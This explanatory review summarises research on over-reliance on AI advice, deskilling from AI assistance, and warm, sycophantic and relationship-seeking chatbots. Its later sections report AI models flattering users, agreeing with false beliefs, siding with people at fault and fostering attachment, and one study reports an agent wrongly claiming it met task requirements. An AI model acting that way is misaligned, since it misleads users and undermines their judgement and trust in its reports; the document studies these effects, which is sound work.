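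Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 37% of questions right if they clicked, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. The researchers had also found the sources to be real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's citations. The sources raised confidence in wrong answers too, so they may make an answer look credible even to people who never open them.

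Some people also rely less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. One answer from Theta, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen by chance, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions.

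A chatbot can also state its doubts in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Like any statement of confidence, an expression of doubt helps only if it is calibrated.

### Showing how the AI reached its verdict

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps people to see separate AI verdicts based on different kinds of evidence. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications.

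When the two verdicts agreed, showing both made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). The agreement gave them no good reason to trust the advice more, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not.

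When the verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict changed almost nothing. They may not have known how to interpret it, because nobody had told them whether conflict was a sign of error. In a real system it might be, and designers could then explain this in the interface. The most successful group, which saw the separate verdicts and a written explanation of each, made the right decision 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every overall verdict.

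### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice. The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). People saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the three forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice, depending on the design.

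| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The figures imply that people lost some of the benefit of the AI's correct advice, with accuracy on the meals where it was right falling from about 72% to 67%. The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs.

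When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing designs, which they liked and trusted least and rated as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy thinking more became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. They were also the ones who liked forcing less than ordinary advice, so a hospital that introduced it might annoy the staff who benefit most.

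Forcing designs don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who had to commit to a diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Forcing also leaves people to find the mistake on their own, as *VArify* (2026) points out about one kind of AI system. For example, a doctor who is made to wait 30 seconds before reading the discharge report still doesn't know which of its 40 statements to check.

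### Giving each case to the stronger party

Instead of helping a person judge every piece of advice, a system can decide who handles each case. Researchers call this "learning to defer" when they train the system to make that choice. In its simplest form, the system estimates the chance $a$ that the AI will be right on a particular case and the chance $h$ that the person will be. It sends the case to the person when

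$$h > a.$$

If the person's time is expensive, $h$ should exceed $a$ by enough to justify the cost.

Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, whether the tissue is ordinary or dense. An AI reads 95% of ordinary scans correctly but only 60% of dense ones. If half the scans are of each kind, the AI alone gets 77.5% right. Sending the dense ones to the doctor raises this to 87.5%. But if the system sends the doctor only the scans on which the AI reports low confidence, and the AI reports 90% confidence on every scan, the doctor receives none and the gain disappears.

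In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini with those of over 420 online participants on reading, factual research, expert knowledge and spotting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which could easily be chance.

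Perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy, because people were right on 8.9% of the questions where the model was wrong. The system couldn't identify those questions, since the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The participants weren't experts and the model was small, so specialists working with a better-calibrated model might gain more.

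Xu and colleagues also tried dividing single questions into parts, with people answering the parts the model was least sure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on one set of expert science questions, though both figures come from small sets of questions. Dividing the questions didn't help at all with spotting deception. Delegation works only if one of the parts covers the important question, and here the model had divided a conversation into topics such as gardening advice, so no part covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

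Systems can also give advice on some cases and stay silent on the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment in which this made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who didn't. Because the silences were random and the advice was always appropriate, the experiment doesn't show whether silence reduces over-reliance.

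### Checking an AI-drafted report

In most tests of designs meant to reduce over-reliance, people choose between answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that few studies cover writing, where people want to work without interruption.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check the work of an AI agent that browses the web and lists its steps. In a first study, people missed small errors that made the result wrong. Participants and the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes.

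The researchers then built a display that listed each task's requirements, with a green tick beside those the agent appeared to have met. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the relevant screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to check answers from an agent running on GPT-5. With the new display, they spotted wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy barely changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. All these figures are rough because only 12 people took part. The ticks could plausibly have reassured people, since a requirement kept its tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

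No experiment has compared all the remedies on a report like the doctor's. The table applies their logic to its two mistakes.

| Design | Wrong dose | Missing allergy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI explains its draft | May make the dose look justified | Little help | More text to read |
| Each statement links to the notes | Easy to catch if the doctor opens the link | There is no statement to link | Up to 40 links to open |
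| The AI marks statements it is unsure of | Caught if the AI was unsure | There is no statement to mark | Unmarked statements may get less attention |
| The doctor lists drugs and allergies first | Caught if the doctor knows the dose or looks it up | Caught if the doctor lists it | A few minutes on every report |
| The doctor writes the sections on drugs and allergies | Avoided unless the doctor makes the mistake | Avoided unless the doctor forgets it | Less time saved |

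Links are probably the best way to catch the wrong dose, provided they open the exact line in the notes. A link to a 30-page record would save the doctor little work, so the cost-benefit account predicts that few doctors would use it. The missing allergy needs another remedy, because reading the draft more carefully won't reveal what it leaves out. Some participants in the agent study had the same problem, since they could check the facts the agent had found but not whether it had searched thoroughly.

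Listing drugs and allergies first would cover both mistakes, and it takes much less time than drafting the whole report. If the AI is known to handle these sections badly, the hospital could leave them entirely to the doctor. The AI then wouldn't have to detect its own mistakes, but the hospital would have to review the arrangement whenever the developer updated the model.

### Whether the remedies survive daily use

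Nearly all these results come from single sessions, often with people paid to concentrate on the task. None of the experiments on explanations, sources or forcing described here shows what happens after a doctor has used the same design for a year.

Designs that reduce over-reliance could weaken with long use, as people may stop questioning the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks. They asked probing questions in the early weeks, but passive agreement rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth. A doctor who must fill in an allergy box before seeing the AI's draft could likewise start typing "none" just to reach it.

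People may also stop using the AI's advice. In the finance experiment, self-described experts accepted less of it as the decisions went on, even though it was always appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own judgement. The decline was slower when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. They also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found AI tools so demanding that they stopped taking the results into account. Adding a forcing step to every case could make people more likely to ignore the advice.

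A 30-second wait before each report adds up to 20 minutes a day for a doctor who signs 40. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing designs for the few cases where they are likely to change the outcome. Finding those cases requires predicting when the AI is wrong and the person could correct it, which confidence scores did badly in Xu and colleagues' study. A hospital could instead use forcing designs where a mistake would do the most harm. The doctor would confirm doses and allergies in every report, however confident the AI was, and read the rest as usual.

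## How working with AI affects human skill

A doctor who checks the doses in an AI-drafted report has to know roughly what the right dose is, or at least notice when one looks odd. Doctors learn this largely by prescribing drugs and writing reports themselves. If the AI takes over the writing, doctors still have to check the reports but get much less of the practice they need to check them well.

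### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. The operator then watches the system and takes over, usually after something has gone wrong. Taking over therefore requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice.

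When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and a classroom course can't replace that. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

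Watching the system doesn't keep a person in practice. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and an operator who has to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

This loss of skill threatens any partnership that relies on a person to catch errors. Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors but wrongly changes 2 of its correct readings, so that together they get 93 right. After several years of mostly agreeing with the AI, the doctor corrects only 1 error and still wrongly changes 2 correct readings. The pair now gets 89 right, fewer than the AI alone, and a hospital that tested them only at the start wouldn't know.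 The tool view has the same problem, because a person who can't recognise a bad result won't know when to press the stop button.

People can end up without a skill in three ways. An experienced radiologist may lose the ability to read scans unaided, and a trainee who always works with AI may never acquire it. People may also give up a skill because it no longer matters, as most sailors with satellite navigation have given up steering by the stars. The evidence on experts losing skills is quite different from the evidence on learners never gaining them.

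### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, and the date of the examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from about three months before its introduction and 648 from about three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed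 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

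Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors had become worse at working without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same argument makes it harder to believe that AI eroded their skill. A lapse in attention seems more likely. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors might recover from such a lapse quickly, but the study was too short to show whether they did.

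In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the analysis covered more than 4,700 matched cases and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others did not change.

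In Poland, by contrast, the centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The longer study has weaknesses too, since its team included developers of the AI system and it left out beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about that study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

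### Students who practised with a chatbot

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

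During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third group had a tutor version of the chatbot. The tutor's prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer.

| | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain chatbot** | 48% higher | 17% lower |
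| **Tutor version** | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The 17% is a relative figure. Students who had used only books averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam, and those who had used the plain chatbot scored about 5 points lower.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied the plain chatbot's answers, so they didn't learn its methods, whether right or wrong. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But when it tended to make logical errors on a practice problem, students who had used it did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem, which suggests they hadn't learned its mistakes.

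Students who used a plain chatbot learned less than those with books, but didn't notice. The AI tutor prevented this harm. Students who used it did far better in practice than those with books but learned no more, though they believed they had done better on the exam.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults using GPT-5, a much stronger model. Participants worked on fraction problems with or without AI, then all attempted three more without it. In the first experiment, those who had used AI got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and AI users could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in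 the AI group.

The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, which removed this bias. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% compared with 77%) but was still statistically significant. AI users also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference in the second could have been due to chance. Because people took the test minutes after the AI disappeared without warning, the result may partly reflect annoyance or lost momentum, and it doesn't show that they were worse at fractions a week later.

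### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, a skill people need to find mistakes in AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

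Anthropic, which published its own account of the study, lists six ways in which participants used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
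| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without AI. Having the AI write everything was just two and a half minutes faster than asking only about concepts. But these groups are tiny. The newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that the best score comes from two people, and that the quiz didn't test writing code, the skill AI helps with most. It also argues that a 35-minute tutorial is little evidence of how programmers develop a skill.

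The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises a different objection in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. He notes that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand. Excluding these people, the AI users were 25% faster. Retyping didn't help them learn either, since they scored as badly as those who pasted the code in. Like Bainbridge's operators filling in their logs, they could copy the code without taking it in.

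Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but suggests that they may make up for this by doing more tasks. A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task needs to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The extra tasks make up for the loss only if they teach what the programmer is missing, since someone who never debugs anything won't learn debugging by doing more tasks.

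Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time. A better model would probably have saved people more time, but they might not have learned more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT. The adults doing fractions used GPT-5 and still did worse once they had to work alone.

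### What preserved learning

People learned more when they kept doing the part of the work they were supposed to learn. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those people got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But people in the AI group chose how to use it, and those who ignored it got 89%, well above the group without AI. This suggests that some of these differences reflect who made each choice.

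In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Some could pay a small part of their bonus to have an AI reveal the position of one object. People who worked alone for longer improved more. The number of requests had no clear link to how much people improved, after accounting for their initial ability and how long they worked alone before asking.

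Wu and colleagues also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they could do without it. An employer who judges a trainee by AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate the trainee's skill. The randomized part of the experiment, which varied the price of help, produced weaker evidence. People with low-priced help improved less than those with none, but the difference was statistically significant only under a lenient test.

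AI can also teach people when it does not do the exercise for them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which the learning gain was 17% with hints from ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. Bastani and colleagues compared their tutor with textbooks and notes, which may explain why it showed no such advantage.

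Even having AI write code doesn't always harm beginners' skills. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes an experiment in which beginners trained with Codex, an early code generator, and also practised modifying code by hand. When they later worked without the AI, including a week after training, they did about as well as learners who had never used it.

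Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether people are using AI to replace practice or to improve it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Ordinary users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests, where AI is banned. The paper suggests that qualifying for those contests filters out people who let AI replace their practice, so those who remain have used it to practise better.

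### Whether people gain new skills instead

An optimist can reply that people who give up one skill have more time for another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter responding to the Polish study. If AI reliably points out growths, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

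This is plausible, but the letter provides no evidence that the doctors did so. Another letter printed with it describes an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and mistook normal tissue for growths more often. They seem more likely to have been waiting for the software's marks than putting the saved attention to better use.

Other evidence that people gain new skills is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) finds that firms with more AI capability ask for a wider range of skills in job adverts, but adverts don't show what workers have learned. In the survey for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 developers said they used AI to learn about new technologies, but some participants were uncomfortable applying what they had learned without it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which argues that AI will augment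 doctors, rates its own evidence at level V, the lowest grade. The improvement among the stronger doctors in the three-year colonoscopy study is better evidence because it was seen in their work without AI.

Some new skills also depend on old ones. A programmer who becomes very good at directing coding agents still has to read code and recognise when it is wrong in order to supervise them. A skill is safer to give up when the tool is available whenever people need it and something other than the lost skill catches the tool's mistakes. Calculators come close to meeting both conditions for arithmetic. Lean meets the second condition for proofs because the software checks each step. An AI that reads scans doesn't meet the second condition if the hospital relies on the doctor to notice its mistakes.

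Whether the lost skill will matter in ten years also depends on how long people stay involved in the work. In the meantime, losses may go unnoticed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data are much better at showing how people use the skills they already have than whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

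### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. Similarly, van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors have scheduled practice without AI and that separate records be kept of how well they do with and without it. The records would show whether a particular doctor needs the practice.

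Doctors who keep up their skills by examining some patients without AI will probably find adenomas in fewer of those patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right and doctors work without AI in one examination in ten, about 8 in every 1,000 patients will go home with no adenoma found when AI would have led the doctor to at least one. The number is lower if the trials overstate the benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

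*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how airlines routinely introduce faults in simulator sessions so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. A hospital could do something similar with old scans, mixing some that an AI had misread with others it had read correctly. It would be better to do this in training than to slip false readings into daily work. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that fails more often. She also wanted training to teach general strategies instead of set responses, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

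Developers can offer learners a mode that gives hints and asks questions, and Claude and ChatGPT already have one. The laptops in the Turkish school gave students only the chatbot assigned to their class, but a student at home who gets tired of hints can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer, and probably won't notice that they learned less.

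## What warm and agreeable AI does to its users

People may misjudge a friendly chatbot's effect on them as badly as the students misjudged their own learning, because the conversation is pleasant and any harm comes later. Such a chatbot may sound warm, agree with users who are wrong, or be relationship-seeking, meaning it acts as if it wanted a personal bond. A good doctor is warm with patients and still tells them when they are mistaken, so in principle a chatbot could do the same.

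### Retraining models to sound warmer

Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies with more empathy and reassurance while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten replies.

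The original and warm versions answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, deferred to the AI or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and a sign of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
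| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher range, 10 to 30 points, without explaining how it relates to the 7.4-point average. The averages reach 10 points only under the worst conditions, such as when the user is sad or believes something false, so the higher figures must come from particular models on particular tasks. Qwen-32b, for example, lost much more accuracy than GPT-4o. For a typical model answering a plain question, 7.4 points is the better estimate. That is still a large increase, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

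Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that the warm style caused the extra errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

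### Whether newer models have the same problem

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the cause. They trained three small open models on nearly 16,000 conversations of the same kind. One version of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies, and another learned from warm rewrites. The table averages their results across the three models.

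| Questions answered correctly | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on ordinary replies did about as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

Model size may explain why the two studies disagree. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the cold test used models with at least 32 billion. The one 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier study was also the only one whose general knowledge clearly suffered. Small models seem easy to damage with any retraining, so their errors are weak evidence about warmth. The cold test is still good evidence for larger models, but it covers only three,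 all from 2024.

A developer can also ask for warmth in the instructions a model receives before each conversation. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss. Results vary by model, though. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small models agreeable or disagreeable personalities, and the agreeable one made only some of them much more sycophantic.

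Nobody seems to have repeated the warmth training on a leading model of 2026. The closest test is *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which varied the instructions given to eight current models. Another AI played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. An automated judge scored sycophancy and coldness separately, counting a reply as cold if, for example, it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings.

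| Instructions | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 1% | 64% | 6% |
| Put accuracy first | 3% | 16% | 7% | 42% |
| Balance accuracy and warmth | 8% | 1% or less | 25% | 1% |

The balanced instructions removed more than half of the sycophancy without making the models colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so they might work less well elsewhere. They also designed the conversations to provoke failures, so ordinary users should see fewer. Still, the results show that a current model can be kind to an anxious user while giving in much less often than it does by default.

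Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that ends after one reply would miss most of them.

### When the AI takes the user's side

Besides factual questions, people ask chatbots whether they treated someone badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

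The Decoder describes one such post, by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often.

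People rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, researchers also varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and the harm didn't depend on which style they used. A chatbot can therefore mislead people by agreeing with them even if it isn't warm.

The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern in three experiments with 2,405 people. But these results concern what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The researchers also heard only one side of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Everyone in the main comparison talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to apologise than they would have been with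 no advice.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk, who had earlier argued for socioaffective alignment, led month-long trials to find out whether people become attached over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors to adjust the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024.

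As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a vector $v$, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking. They added a multiple of it to the model's own numbers $h$:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the model behaves as usual. At $\lambda = 1$, it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, confides in the user and acts as if it cared about them. At $\lambda = -1$, it is formal and distant. Adjusting $\lambda$ allows finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily override the setting through conversation.

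In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings of the dial. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

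The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the distant ones, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No significant difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
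| Wanting AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14 |

The relationship-seeking AI's advantage in engagement shrank about equally because people gradually tired of it and because they grew to like the distant one. A company that relied on first impressions would therefore have overestimated how much people wanted the friendlier version.

Meanwhile, attachment grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary sadness about something ending. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, which one would not expect in a deepening friendship.

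About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 users (about 4 in 100), and one for every 11 among those who also talked about personal matters. This pattern is much milder than addiction, since they measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended.

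A month of using relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve mental or social health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, its users differed from users of distant AI by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a modest average benefit or harm over the month is unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to relationship-seeking AI, but this effect faded over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

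Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around $\lambda = 0.5$, and people found the most intense version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and scores were trending upward. Developers who adjust a model until users like it best could therefore end up with roughly the version that makes users most attached.

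Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or to their health. They noticed the feature, rating the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. It also made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend. Memory may have other drawbacks, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with a stored profile of a user agreed with that user more.

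Lena, the imaginary newcomer who talks to a chatbot for an hour most evenings, uses it far more than participants in this trial had to. She also uses it by choice, whereas they followed a schedule.

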